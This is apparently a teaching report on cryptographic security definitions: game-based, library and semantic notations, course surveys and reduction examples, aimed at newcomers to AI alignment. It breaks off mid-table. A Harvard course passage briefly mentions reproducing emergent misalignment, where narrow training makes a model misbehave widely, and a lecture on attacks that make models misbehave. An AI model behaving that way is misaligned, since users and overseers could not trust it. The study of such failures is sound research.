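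*Companion to Cryptographic Primitives, Protocols and Proofs* (Brzuska and Lipiäinen, 2025) is a reference for their course at Aalto University in Finland. It defines eight basic tools in a uniform format and explains how to judge a new definition. According to the book, a good definition is clearly motivated and clearly described. Its author should also compare it with existing definitions and say which choices were necessary and which were arbitrary or merely convenient. A teacher could use these criteria almost unchanged as a list of what students must hand in.

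Brzuska and Lipiäinen give two rules for choosing an adversary's powers. First, the adversary in the definition may be able to do more than a real attacker, but never less. Second, the definition must exclude trivial attacks, meaning those that no cryptographic system could stop. For example, an attacker who forces a user to reveal a key can read that user's messages whatever the cipher. The 2002 security proof for SSH broke the first rule because it left out partial packets.

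The advice to err on the side of a stronger adversary comes from network security, where designers can often defend against one. A student who follows it for an AI model may write a definition that no trained model meets, and then have to justify a narrower class of adversaries.

*Introduction to Cryptographic Definitions*, by Guo, Susilo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), is the book whose stated purpose is closest to the learner's. It has 226 pages in eight chapters, starts from sets and functions, treats syntax separately from security, and ends its chapters with exercises. The publisher advertises that it enables readers to "validate and propose cryptographic definitions", but gives no evidence that readers can do this afterwards. A teacher should therefore try a chapter on one or two students before building a course around the book.

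| Text | What it asks of the reader | Teaching of definitions | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Lindell | Proofs, some probability | One excellent early section, then mostly schemes and proofs | First lesson; standard experiments |
| Bellare and Rogaway | Proofs, some probability | One good discussion, then mostly tools | Concrete bounds |
| Goldreich | Complexity theory | Extensive, with alternatives compared | Semantic security |
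| Pass and Shelat | Complexity theory, proofs | Strong on what "learning something" means | Simulators |
| Barak | Proofs, basic probability | Moderate, at high speed | Overview of the field |
| Boneh and Shoup | Proofs, patience with detail | Careful finished definitions | Looking up single topics |
| Rosulek | A little programming | One chapter on writing them, then one format throughout | Main text for beginners |
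| Brzuska and Lipiäinen | Comfort with pseudocode | Rules for judging them, and many examples | Reference beside another text |
| Guo and colleagues | Sets and functions, according to the publisher | The stated purpose of the book | Trial with a few students |

### One definition in three notations

Books can present the same security property very differently. One example is secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack, which requires an encryption scheme to hide a message even from an adversary that can get other messages of its choice encrypted under the same key. Real attackers sometimes have this power, for instance when they can get a server to encrypt text they supply.

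Katz and Lindell write it as an experiment with numbered steps:

1. The challenger generates a key k.
2. The adversary may ask an oracle to encrypt any messages it likes under k. It then submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin b and returns c, an encryption of m_b.
4. The adversary may go on using the oracle, and then outputs a guess b′.
5. The adversary wins if b′ = b.

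The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. In this report, an adversary that wins with probability 1/2 + δ has advantage 2δ.

A beginner can follow this as a story, since the steps happen in order and each has one actor. It is also easy to edit, and deleting the oracle in steps 2 and 4 leaves a weaker definition, for an adversary that only eavesdrops. A beginner can also ask why each condition is there. For example, Garg's Berkeley lectures, *CS171*, note on the slide with the eavesdropper's version of the game that the definition does not require encryption to hide message length. Without the equal-length rule, an adversary could trivially win against ordinary encryption by submitting "no" and a thousand-page report, then using the ciphertext's size to tell which was encrypted.

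One smaller difficulty is the dense notation, which puts the attack, the adversary and the scheme in the name of the experiment. Another is that the coin flip makes students think of the adversary as guessing a bit, when the point is that the adversary can't tell two situations apart.

Rosulek writes the two situations as a pair of small programs, which he calls libraries. With the names simplified, they are:

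```
Left library                  Right library

k ← KeyGen()                  k ← KeyGen()

ask(mL, mR):                  ask(mL, mR):
    return Enc(k, mL)             return Enc(k, mR)
```

The adversary is any program that calls `ask` any number of times with pairs of equal-length messages, then outputs 0 or 1. The scheme is secure if no efficient program outputs 1 noticeably more often with one library than with the other. If the right-hand library is world 1, the difference between the probabilities of outputting 1 with each library is exactly the advantage.

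A student can see everything the adversary may do by reading the inputs and outputs of `ask`, and the worlds differ by a single letter. A small change to the code can also produce a different definition. For example, moving the line `k ← KeyGen()` inside `ask` gives every call a fresh key, which defines security for keys that encrypt only one message.

The format also makes some things harder to see. The adversary can get an encryption of m by calling `ask(m, m)`, which returns one in both worlds, but a beginner may miss this because there is no separate encryption oracle. Attacks with several stages need more subroutines and some memory shared between them, which makes the code harder to read.

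Comparing two worlds is less natural still when the adversary wins by producing something, such as a forged message. Brzuska and Lipiäinen explain how to convert such a game. One world contains the real system, which would accept a forgery, and the other contains an ideal system that accepts only messages the user really sent. The adversary can tell them apart only by finding a forgery. But "produce a forgery" is easier to understand, and a student defining an AI failure will often want to say "find an input on which the model does this".

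Goldreich's semantic form says most directly what secrecy means. The adversary uses the encryption oracle and then chooses three things: a way of drawing a random message x, a hint h(x) about it, and a fact f(x) that it will try to guess. It receives the hint and an encryption of x, and may go on using the oracle. A simulator has to guess the same kind of fact without the oracle or the ciphertext. It gets only the hint and the length of x. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary A has an efficient simulator A′ for which

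Pr(A guesses f(x)) − Pr(A′ guesses f(x)) ≤ a negligible amount.

Suppose x is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no " otherwise (the space makes the lengths equal), and the adversary tries to guess x with no hint. The simulator can always answer "yes" and be right 90 percent of the time. An adversary that is also right 90 percent of the time has therefore learned nothing, although that rate sounds like a successful attack.

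Goldreich also requires the simulator to choose the message distribution, the hint and the fact with the same probabilities as the adversary, a condition that is easy to overlook. Without it, the simulator could choose a distribution that always produces the same message and guess perfectly, so every encryption scheme would count as secure. Asking students why this condition is needed is a good test of whether they have understood the definition.

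The drawback of the semantic form is its nested quantifiers. To break a scheme in the other two notations, a student gives one adversary and calculates its score. In the semantic form, the student must also show that no simulator does nearly as well. It is also easy to accidentally swap the quantifiers in "for every adversary there is a simulator".

One attack shows how the three compare. Take any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext:

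- In Katz and Lindell's experiment, the adversary asks the oracle to encrypt m₀ and compares the result with c. It wins every time, so its advantage is 1.
- With Rosulek's libraries, the adversary calls `ask(m₀, m₀)` and then `ask(m₀, m₁)`, and outputs 1 if the results differ. They never differ with the left library and always do with the right one, so its advantage is again 1.
- In Goldreich's form, the adversary makes x equal to m₀ or m₁ with probability 1/2 each and tries to guess x. The oracle tells it the answer every time, while no simulator is right more than half the time.

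Cryptographers have proved that a scheme secure under one of the three definitions is secure under all of them. The concrete bounds differ, though, because Rosulek's adversary may submit many pairs of differing messages and Katz and Lindell's may submit only one. If no adversary in Katz and Lindell's experiment has an advantage above ε, an adversary of about the same running time that submits q pairs to Rosulek's libraries can have an advantage of up to q × ε.

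Students should probably start with Rosulek's form if they program and with the experiment if they don't, then write the semantic form to check the meaning. Not every teacher would leave meaning until last, but Kalai (2025), an experienced lecturer, finds a game more intuitive for a simpler definition too, that of perfect secrecy. *Lecture 2* of her MIT course presents Shannon's version beside an equivalent game in which an adversary tries to tell two encrypted messages apart. She states her preference in *Lecture 1*, where she also points out that Shannon's version never mentions an adversary.

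### Courses that join the two fields

MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (6.S976, 2026), taught by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, is the course closest to what a newcomer needs. Students need an algorithms course and an introduction to machine learning, or the instructors' permission. They don't need any background in cryptography, which the course teaches in lectures 4 and 5 of 26.

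The later modules cover watermarking (hiding a detectable signal in a model's output), then verification, robustness and alignment, and privacy and security. The tentative schedule had two lectures on alignment, but a later version, made after a class was cancelled, has one. The grade is 45 percent final project, 25 percent problem sets, 20 percent scribe notes and 10 percent participation. Students write the scribe notes in groups of two or three, with each group covering one lecture.

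In MIT's opening lecture, the instructors give a recipe: define the task, model the adversary, define what it means for a solution to be secure, build a solution, and prove that the solution is secure if some assumption holds. They propose the same recipe for machine learning, with "trustworthy" in place of "secure". If the definition is provably impossible to meet, they suggest weakening the definition, weakening the adversary, or looking for new assumptions.

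*Lecture 4*, the students' notes by Moraitaki and Pulling (2026), contains a full example of this. It starts from perfect secrecy and shows why it needs at least as many keys as messages. If four messages are equally likely and there are only two keys, any given ciphertext can decrypt to at most two messages. The probability of each of the others falls from 1/4 to 0, so the ciphertext reveals information about the message. The notes then explain the three changes that modern cryptography made: it limits the adversary to polynomial time, accepts a negligible advantage, and assumes that some problems are hard.

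The notes also contain a mistake that is useful for teaching. Their game for secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack when both parties share a secret key leaves out the encryption oracle. The adversary submits two messages, sees one of them encrypted, and guesses which it was, so the game tests secrecy only for a single message.

The one-time pad, which adds a random key to the message bit by bit, is secure under the definition in the notes but not under the one with an oracle. An adversary with an oracle can ask for an encryption of 00000. If the key is 10111, the answer is also 10111, so the adversary learns the key, can decrypt everything and has an advantage of 1. In the public-key version, the adversary needs no oracle because it holds the public key and can encrypt messages on its own. This may be why the notes leave out the oracle.

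The pace is the main drawback for a newcomer. In 17 pages, the notes for lecture 4 go from the definition of a cipher to the theorem that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. The plan for MIT's *Lecture 5* (2026) already includes proofs that some things are impossible to learn efficiently. A student who has never written a security game should read an undergraduate text first.

Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026) is a graduate seminar on cryptography and AI for students with more background. It requires an introductory cryptography course, two advanced theory courses, or an instructor's approval. Its description sets out a "cryptographic mindset" of stating the adversary explicitly, formalising definitions and assumptions, proving when they can be met, and arguing from the messy real world that they are meaningful.

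Students gave most of the lectures, with another student assisting each speaker. The instructors set questions that suit any reading group. In the week on model stealing, where an attacker copies a model by querying it, they asked how to define the security of a successful defence.

Students in Harvard's AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), were expected to know proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning and Python. The course did not require cryptography or include a lecture on it. The closest lecture was the third, which covered attacks that make models misbehave and lessons from software security. The omission is weak evidence that Barak, the cryptographer who taught the course, considers cryptography unnecessary for AI safety, because the 13 meetings also had to cover model training, interpretability, economic effects and military uses.

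Applicants to Harvard's first AI safety course had to submit a "Homework Zero", according to the *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). It required them to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that 274 interested students filled in forms. The midterm and final assignments also centred on reproducing and extending research. The teaching assistant liked reproductions partly because they are hard to do and easy to check.

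In the evaluation published by Harvard (2025), 35 students gave the course an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. These ratings measure satisfaction, and nobody tested whether students could define anything precisely. Some asked for more technical lectures and optional problem sets, so students in a course like this might welcome a short unit on definitions.

### Small reading groups

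A newcomer without a course nearby can use a format that Goldreich recommends, a reading group that students run themselves. On his page *Current Teaching*, he offers to supervise such groups and suggests three to five highly motivated people, never more than six. He supplies an outline of what to read, and the students decide how to carry it out. They are meant to work through the material on their own and brainstorm with one another.

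His outline for a cryptography course takes two semesters. The first covers one-way functions, pseudorandomness and zero-knowledge proofs, and the second covers encryption, signatures and general protocols. That order suits future cryptographers, who will need these tools to build things. A group interested in definitions should read about encryption much earlier, since secrecy is easier to picture than a one-way function.

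Goldreich reports no results from these groups, so the case for the format rests on the judgement of an experienced teacher. Small groups suit the task because somebody has to defend a definition while the others look for bad systems that meet it, and in a large group most people would only watch. But a group of beginners can agree on a mistake. Even the public notes for a course taught by two leading cryptographers left out the oracle, so a group should compare each definition it writes with one in a textbook and occasionally ask somebody with experience to look at its work.

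### Two reading routes

These two routes are this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested them. The hours are guesses for a reader who knows some probability and has written proofs. Chapter numbers refer to the free 2021 draft of Rosulek and the third edition of Katz and Lindell. Both routes leave out number theory and the design of particular ciphers because a learner can write a security game without them.

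The 15-hour route aims to get a learner to the point of writing a simple game and attacking it:

| Hours | Read or do | Skip | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Katz and Lindell, chapter 1, on formal definitions | The historical ciphers in the same chapter | It shows weak definitions and why they fail |
| 1 | Brzuska and Lipiäinen, section 1.1 | Sections 1.2 to 1.5, on computation, assumptions and probability | It has the rules for choosing an adversary's powers |
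| 5 | Rosulek, chapters 1 and 2 | Chapter 3, on secret sharing | These chapters teach the format and how to write a definition in it |
| 2 | Rosulek, chapter 4 | | It explains limits on running time and negligible probabilities |
| 2 | Rosulek, chapter 5, the definition of a generator and its use in encryption | Ways to lengthen a generator's output | The definition is short, and the learner can attack bad generators by hand |
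| 2 | Rosulek, chapter 7, the definition and the argument that encryption must be random | Chapter 6 and the construction that depends on it, and chapters 8 to 15 | It adds an adversary that chooses messages |
| 2 | Write that definition in all three notations and run the attack on repeated ciphertexts in each | | Translating exposes conditions that a reader passes over |

A learner without access to Katz and Lindell can read Bellare and Rogaway's discussion of encryption instead, which covers similar ground and is free.

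The 60-hour route begins with the same 15 hours and adds 45. It is for somebody who expects to write definitions as part of their research and will need simulators and winning rules of more than one kind:

| Hours | Read or do | Skip | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Katz and Lindell, chapters 2 and 3 | Modes of operation, which are ways to encrypt long messages | The learner meets familiar ideas in another notation, with full proofs |
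| 6 | Katz and Lindell, chapters 4 and 5, definitions and first examples | Efficient constructions | Forgery is a game of finding something. The chosen-ciphertext game has to forbid a trivial win, which is asking the oracle to decrypt the challenge |
| 5 | Brzuska and Lipiäinen, sections 2.3 and 3, and appendices A and B | Sections 4 and 6, on theorems and their proofs | They put many definitions in one format and compare ways of scoring |
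| 7 | Goldreich, volume 2, section 5.2 and the part of 5.4 on chosen-plaintext attacks | Volume 1, the constructions in section 5.3, and chapters 6 and 7 | The equivalence proof connects "learns nothing" with "can't tell apart" |
| 6 | Pass and Shelat, chapter 4, up to the definition of zero knowledge | The longer protocols that follow | It is a short introduction to simulators |
| 4 | MIT's opening slides, and sections 1 to 4 of Moraitaki and Pulling | Sections 6 to 8 of the notes, on one-way functions | They connect the method with machine learning, and the learner can repair the faulty game |
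| 6 | Meet in a group of three to five and attack one another's definitions | | Other people find faults that the writer can't see |

A reader who falls behind should drop Goldreich first, because Pass and Shelat cover the idea of a simulator in less time and the semantic definition above is enough to follow most later uses of the term. The reader should drop the group meetings last, because they are the only part of the longer route in which other people test the learner's definitions.

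## Teaching the step from a worry to a security game

A first lesson on definitions can start before students have read anything. The teacher states a worry, "nobody should be able to read my message", and asks what an encryption scheme must do to count as secure. Students propose definitions, and for each one the class finds an insecure scheme that meets it.

In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell report that they have asked students this question many times and often get the answers in the same order. They give no numbers and don't say whether those students later wrote better definitions, so the case for the lesson is based on their teaching experience.

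### Before the first question

Rosulek and Albrecht both define the syntax and correctness of encryption before they discuss security. Rosulek's lesson, *How to Write a Security Definition* (online at LibreTexts), defines an encryption scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret key, Enc turns a key and a message into a ciphertext, and Dec turns a key and a ciphertext back into a message.

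Students need the correctness requirement because a bad scheme only counts as a counterexample if it is an encryption scheme. A scheme that turns every message into a row of zeros would meet any secrecy definition the class proposes, because it hides the message completely. But nobody could decrypt the result, so the scheme fails correctness and the class can set it aside. A scheme that returns the message unchanged can serve as a counterexample, because decryption works.

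Barak warns his students that a single counterexample, however silly it looks, is enough to reject a definition. Somebody will still protest, "But that's not what I meant!" Katz and Lindell reply that this is the point, because it is often hard to write down what one means. Albrecht's slides present bad schemes as a line or two of code. Students should answer each other in the same way, because a scheme either meets a definition or doesn't, while they can argue for ten minutes over whether the definition "seems weak".

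### The ladder of failed definitions

The first three proposals are often the ones that Katz and Lindell reject in their opening chapter. "Nobody can find the key" fails because a scheme that sends the message unencrypted meets this definition, and *Teaching cryptography* includes a short proof. The ciphertext is the message itself, which doesn't depend on the key, so an eavesdropper's guess at an n-bit key is right with probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ, whatever she does. Barak urges students to reread the argument until they are sure they understand why the scheme is secure under the definition. Here beginners have to learn to separate what a definition requires from what its author hoped for.

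"Nobody can find the whole message" fails as a definition of secure encryption because a scheme can meet it by hiding a tenth of the message and revealing the rest. Katz and Lindell give the example of an employment contract, which is mostly standard text. Encrypting the contract is pointless if the scheme reveals the salary.

The definition "nobody can find any single character" is supposed to fail because a scheme can meet it and still reveal whether a salary is above $100,000. A careful student may object that this gives away a character, because if the contract writes every salary with six digits, a "no" means the first digit is 0 unless the salary is exactly $100,000. The student is right, and the teacher can switch to a scheme that reveals only whether the sum of the digits is odd. If all strings from 000000 to 999999 are equally likely, each digit is still equally likely to be any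 of the ten after this leak, but the attacker has learned something about the salary.

Under the next candidate definition, the attacker learns "no meaningful information" about the message. Rejecting this definition doesn't require a bad scheme as a counterexample, because "meaningful" is undefined. Katz and Lindell argue that a definition should suit every possible use, since encryption code often ends up in general libraries and its designers can't foresee how people will use it. They therefore drop "meaningful" and require that the attacker be unable to compute any function of the message.

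Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet. If most employees earn less than $100,000, an attacker can guess that a particular salary is below that and usually be right without looking at the ciphertext. One of the drafts in Barak's own list fails in a similar way. It requires that, for every message and every eavesdropper, the probability of recovering the message be at most 2⁻ⁿ. But if the message is all zeros, an eavesdropper who always answers "all zeros" recovers it every time.

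Barak then changes the definition so that the message is chosen at random, which makes it too weak again. A scheme that reveals the first half of a long random message satisfies it, and real messages may be as predictable as "attack today" or "attack tomorrow". The lesson should include at least one definition that is too strong, because a class that has only seen weak ones will learn to fix every problem by strengthening the definition.

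### From "learns nothing" to two messages

The fix is to ask what the ciphertext adds to what the attacker could already guess. This is semantic security, which requires that an adversary with the ciphertext be hardly better at computing facts about the message than a simulator without it.

Students have now reached a good definition, but it is awkward to use. The two-message game is easier to use. The adversary names two messages, m₀ and m₁, the challenger encrypts one of them, and the adversary must tell which one.

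One direction of the connection is simple. If an adversary does well in the game, let the message be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability, and let the fact be which of the two it is. The ciphertext helps the adversary compute that fact, so the scheme isn't semantically secure.

It is more surprising that two messages are enough. Barak proves this for perfect secrecy, where the eavesdropper, Eve, has unlimited computing power, and a teacher can work through a small case on the board. Suppose four messages are equally likely and Eve names the right one 55 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent she would get by guessing.

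1. Add up the probability that Eve names each message when the challenger encrypts that message. The total is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2.
2. Add up the probability that she names each message when the challenger always encrypts the first one. She names at most one message, so the total is at most 1.
3. The first message contributes equally to both totals. The other three must therefore account for the gap of at least 1.2, and one of them must account for at least 0.4.

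An adversary in the game submits the first message as m₀ and that one as m₁, runs Eve on the ciphertext, and outputs 1 if she names m₁. Its advantage, the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two worlds, is at least 0.4. Cryptographers have proved the corresponding result for efficient adversaries and semantic security, but the proof is a reduction and can wait for a later lesson.

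The game is easier to use because the student doesn't have to rule out a simulator. The adversary already knows both messages, and comparing the two worlds cancels out anything it could have guessed. The student also doesn't have to choose a probability distribution or a fact.

After reaching a definition for block ciphers, which encrypt short blocks of fixed length, Albrecht checks it against the earlier failures. The same check works well here, and each flawed scheme gives the attacker an advantage of 1. The scheme that sends everything unencrypted fails on any two different messages of equal length. The scheme that reveals nine tenths of the message fails on two messages that differ in that part. The scheme that reveals whether the digits add up to an odd number fails on two salaries if one sum is odd and the other is even.

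### Rosulek's procedure

Rosulek reaches a game without a ladder of failures, by asking questions about one sentence. He starts with the requirement that ciphertexts look like "random junk" to an attacker. He then asks where each input to Enc comes from. The victim draws the key, keeps it secret and uses it for only one message, while the attacker chooses the message. Rosulek adds these conditions to the sentence and rewrites it as a subroutine that the adversary may call. Kobeissi, in *Provable Security & Computational Cryptography*, adds a comment to each line saying who acts:

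```
attack(m):               // adversary chooses m
    k ← KeyGen()         // victim draws a key
    c ← Enc(k, m)        // victim encrypts
    return c             // adversary sees c
```

In the other world, the subroutine ignores m and returns a random string. A scheme is good if no adversary can tell the two worlds apart. Students can reuse this procedure for things other than encryption, because they only have to list each input and output and decide who controls it.

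Rosulek then writes a second definition, in which the adversary submits two messages and the subroutine encrypts either the left one or the right one. A one-time pad that adds a 0 to the end of every ciphertext helps students compare the two definitions. This scheme still hides the message completely, so every adversary in the two-message game has advantage 0. But an adversary that outputs 1 when the last bit is 0 does so every time with real ciphertexts and half the time with random strings, so its advantage against the "random junk" definition is 1/2. The "random junk" definition therefore excludes a good scheme, at least if the worry is only that somebody might read the message.

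Students often find it strange that the adversary chooses the messages, and ask what is left to hide from somebody who already knows them. In the two-message game, the only secret is which message the challenger encrypted. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, the first chapter of Rosulek's new edition, explains more generally why the adversary gets to choose. Letting the adversary choose a value means that security must hold however that value comes about. People often encrypt things in response to outside events, so outsiders usually have some influence over the message.

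Rogaway defends an equally generous definition for block ciphers on more practical grounds. Good ciphers seem to meet it, and it leads to simple proofs. He says it was never meant to describe a real attacker's powers in a particular use of the cipher.

### Putting a number on a leak

In the examples so far, the adversary always wins against a bad scheme. Students should also calculate the adversary's advantage when the leak is partial. Suppose the ciphertext reveals a bit that equals the message's last bit with probability 0.6. The adversary submits an m₀ that ends in 0 and an m₁ that ends in 1, then outputs the leaked bit.

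- If the challenger encrypts m₁, the adversary outputs 1 with probability 0.6.
- If the challenger encrypts m₀, it outputs 1 with probability 0.4.

The advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A beginner may report 0.6, the probability of a correct guess, without accounting for the 0.5 that anyone can get by tossing a coin.

Another beginner may choose two messages that both end in 1. The adversary then outputs 1 with probability 0.6 in both worlds, so its advantage is 0. This result doesn't show that the scheme is secure, because the definition covers every adversary, including those that choose their messages well.

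### Letting the adversary request encryptions

The game so far covers one message per key. Albrecht shows what goes wrong when the same key encrypts more than one. Bob asks Alice, without encryption, whether she likes pizza, and she replies with an encrypted "YES!DEFINITELY!!". He then asks whether she wants to commit all the crimes. If her second reply is the same ciphertext as the first, an eavesdropper knows that she gave both questions the same answer.

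The class can add this worry to the game by giving the adversary an oracle that encrypts any message it chooses under the same key. Every deterministic, stateless scheme is insecure in this new game. In such a scheme, Enc uses no randomness and keeps no state between messages, so the same key and message always give the same ciphertext. The adversary can therefore use the matching attack from the comparison of notations, asking the oracle to encrypt m₀ and checking whether the result matches the challenger's ciphertext.

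The advantage is exactly 1 because a match is certain if the challenger encrypts m₀ and impossible if it encrypts m₁. A match in the second case would require Dec to turn one ciphertext into two different messages. The attack works no matter how long the key is or how complicated the cipher is. It also relies on correctness, which students may have thought of as a formality.

The history of the one-time pad shows that the danger is real. If somebody uses the same pad twice, adding the two ciphertexts bit by bit cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. According to Barak, the Soviets reused pads in the 1940s because making enough of them was a burden. American codebreakers noticed in 1943, and over the following decades their project exposed hundreds of spies.

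The teacher should show that the new definition is achievable, or students may suspect that the adversary now has too much power. A simple scheme uses a secret table of about a million random 128-bit strings as its key. To encrypt a 128-bit message, Enc picks a random row, adds that row's string to the message, and sends the result with the row number. The adversary learns nothing about which message the challenger encrypted unless the oracle uses the same row. The chance of that is at most about 0.001 after 1,000 requests, so the adversary's advantage is at most about 0.001 too. A 16-megabyte key is impractical for messages this short, but the scheme shows that randomness defeats the matching attack.

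### Repairing a trivial win

Two versions of the employment contract, one with a salary of $90,000 and the other with $110,000, differ in length by one character. Without the equal-length rule, an adversary could submit both and use the length of the ciphertext to tell which one was encrypted, which is the same leak that defeated the third definition on the ladder.

Albrecht adds a line to the game that makes the oracle return an error instead of a ciphertext when the adversary submits two messages of different length. A scheme can therefore reveal the length of a message and still meet the definition, and students should say so next to it. Anyone who needs to hide whether a salary has five digits or six must pad the number before encrypting it.

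Students also have to decide whether an attack is a trivial win or reveals a fault in the scheme. A useful test is whether a reasonable scheme could resist the attack. The table scheme resists the matching attack, so the game should allow that attack. Students may want to block it by forbidding the adversary from asking the oracle about m₀ or m₁, but then deterministic schemes could pass and the eavesdropper could still connect Alice's two answers. The length attack is a trivial win, because a scheme could resist it only by padding every message to the length of the longest, and there is no longest if the scheme accepts messages of any length.

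A rule like this should also forbid as little as possible. Albrecht shows a few lines of Python that compress a message before giving it to a secure encryption scheme. An adversary can submit a thousand copies of the letter "a" and a thousand random characters. The rule allows these messages because they have the same length, but the first compresses to a few dozen bytes and the second hardly shrinks. The ciphertext's length therefore reveals which one the challenger encrypted, so the combined scheme rightly loses the game even though its encryption step is secure.

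### Who moves first

The order of moves in a game is the order of the quantifiers in the definition. The claim is "there exists a system such that, for every adversary, the advantage is small". A beginner who writes "for every adversary there exists a system" weakens the claim, because the system can then depend on the adversary. Swapping the order of proposals and worlds in Christiano's method has the same effect.

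An example with letter shifts shows the difference. It has 26 systems with no key and 26 adversaries, both numbered 0 to 25. System i moves every letter i places along the alphabet. Adversary j submits "attack" as m₀ and "defend" as m₁, moves the letters of the ciphertext back j places, and outputs 1 if the result is "defend".

Adversary 3 has an advantage of 1 against system 3 and 0 against the other 25. So for each adversary there is a system that defeats it, but no system is secure against all of them, because each system loses to one adversary. In practice, attackers study a system after its designer has published it, so the designer needs the stronger claim that a single system is secure against every adversary.

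The challenger should draw the key at random after the adversary is fixed, and the advantage should be measured over that draw. A student who writes "for every key, no adversary can win" has written a definition that no scheme can meet, because for any key there is an adversary with that key written into its program, and it can decrypt everything. Albrecht makes a similar point about generators. If a generator always produces the same string, some simple program recognises that string, so the generator needs a random seed.

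Students can avoid most of these mistakes by writing the moves as a numbered list, with a name beside each:

1. The author of the definition states the adversary's limits.
2. The designer publishes the system.
3. The attacker chooses an adversary within those limits, knowing the system.
4. The challenger draws a key and picks a world.
5. The adversary makes its requests, names its two messages, and gives an answer.

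### Choices and mistakes

All the definitions in this lesson fit a template from Katz and Lindell, in which a scheme is secure if no adversary with a specified power can achieve a specified break. The table divides the power and the break into smaller choices. Some of the mistakes come from drafts and questions that these teachers discuss, and others from working out what happens when a student changes one part of the game.

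| Choice | In the encryption game | Mistake to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary knows | The algorithms and both messages | Keeping the algorithms secret, so that the guarantee ends when somebody leaks them |
| What it sees | The ciphertexts | Leaving out something a real attacker can observe, such as how much power a smart card uses |
| What it chooses | The two messages, and everything it sends to the oracle | Drawing the messages at random, which lets a scheme reveal half of each |
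| How it behaves | Any way it likes, within its limits | Describing one strategy, such as trying every key |
| Who moves first | The designer, then the attacker, then the challenger | Swapping "there exists a system" and "for every adversary" |
| What the challenger does | Draws a key, picks a world and encrypts | Giving it a step that nobody could carry out |
| What the adversary may not do | Submit messages of different length | Forbidding an attack that a good scheme would resist |
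| What counts as winning | Behaving differently in the two worlds | Counting correct guesses without allowing for luck |

It is easy to miss that a game's challenger could never run. When Albrecht first shows his game for block ciphers, one world uses a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. He then tells the class that nobody could play this game and asks why. With 128-bit blocks, the challenger would have to write down a table with 2¹²⁸ entries before starting. To fix this, the challenger chooses each entry only when the adversary asks for it.

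### How long to spend, and in what order

Katz and Lindell explain every step from a worry to a definition in ordinary prose in their first chapter and leave the formulas for the next two. Albrecht starts with pseudorandom generators and then asks his class to define security for block ciphers. By the time he reaches encryption, his students have seen two games and several failed definitions.

Courses that also cover how to build schemes tend to introduce the encryption oracle later. Brown University's *Introduction to Cryptography and Computer Security* covers syntax and perfect secrecy in the second lecture, semantic security in the third, and chosen-plaintext attacks in the fifth. According to its table of contents, the new edition of *The Joy of Cryptography* covers message length and deterministic encryption in chapter 8, after three chapters on the pseudorandom tools that practical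 schemes need.

Newcomers to alignment don't need to wait that long, because the matching attack and the table scheme don't depend on those tools. Two sessions of about 90 minutes should be enough, though this is a guess. The first can cover the ladder, the two-message game and the partial leak. The second can add the oracle and the length rule, then finish with the order of moves, which is easier to explain once students have a complete game to rearrange.

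If time runs short, the teacher should drop the proof that two messages are enough and keep the failed definitions. Students can look up the proof later, but they need practice seeing their own definitions fail and changing them.

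## Teaching reductions and simulation

A student who has written a security game doesn't yet know whether any system can meet it. For the table scheme, a short calculation bounded every adversary's advantage, but few practical systems allow that. Graduate courses therefore teach reductions. They also teach simulation, which suits requirements like "nobody should learn anything beyond this".

Bitansky's *Introduction to Cryptography* (2026), a graduate course at New York University, covers reductions in the third class and zero-knowledge proofs in the ninth. Someone who only wants to write definitions can probably manage with one worked example of each.

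### One reduction, step by step

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message. With a pseudorandom generator G, the key can be shorter. Alice and Bob share a 100-bit seed s. To send a 200-bit message, Alice computes the pad G(s) and adds it to the message bit by bit. Bob computes the same pad and adds it again, which cancels it. They use each seed for only one message.

The claim is that if G is a good generator, no efficient adversary does well in the two-message game. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on simulation, gives the argument in one sentence, but a class needs to see the steps.

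Suppose an adversary A has advantage δ against the encryption. Nobody needs to know how A works. The proof builds a second algorithm, D, which attacks the generator and uses A as a subroutine:

1. D presses the button in the generator's game once and receives a 200-bit string r, which is either G(s) or truly random.
2. D starts A, which names two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. D tosses a fair coin b, adds r to m_b, and gives A the result as the ciphertext.
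4. A answers 0 or 1. D outputs 1 if the answer equals b, and 0 otherwise.

If r came from the generator, A is playing the game in which it has advantage δ, so its answer equals b with probability 1/2 + δ/2. If r is truly random, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption, which has the same distribution for both messages, so A is right with probability exactly 1/2. D's advantage is the difference, δ/2. So if every algorithm that runs for at most t steps has an advantage below ε against G, every adversary that runs for slightly fewer steps has an advantage below 2ε against the encryption.

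The weak generator whose last bit is 1 with probability 0.75 is a good check on the reduction. Suppose A submits an m₀ that ends in 0 and an m₁ that ends in 1, and outputs 1 if the ciphertext ends in 0. It outputs 1 with probability 0.75 when the challenger encrypts m₁ and 0.25 when it encrypts m₀, so its advantage is 0.5. When D runs this A, A's answer equals b exactly when r ends in 1. D therefore outputs the last bit of r, which is the original attack on this generator and has an advantage of 0.25.

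Students can easily reverse the argument. A student who uses an attack on the generator to build an attack on the encryption has shown that a bad generator gives bad encryption, but still has to show that a good generator gives secure encryption. Students can also mistakenly let D use something it doesn't have, such as the seed. D can simulate the challenger here because doing so requires only r.

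The proof covers only the game it is stated for. This scheme is deterministic, so the matching attack still breaks it once the adversary has an encryption oracle.

### Changing one message at a time

Now suppose Alice sends 2²⁰ messages, about a million, each with a fresh seed. The adversary submits two lists of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the whole left list or the whole right list. The hybrid argument bounds the adversary's advantage by moving from one list to the other one message at a time. With only three messages, the steps are:

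| Step | The challenger encrypts |
|---|---|
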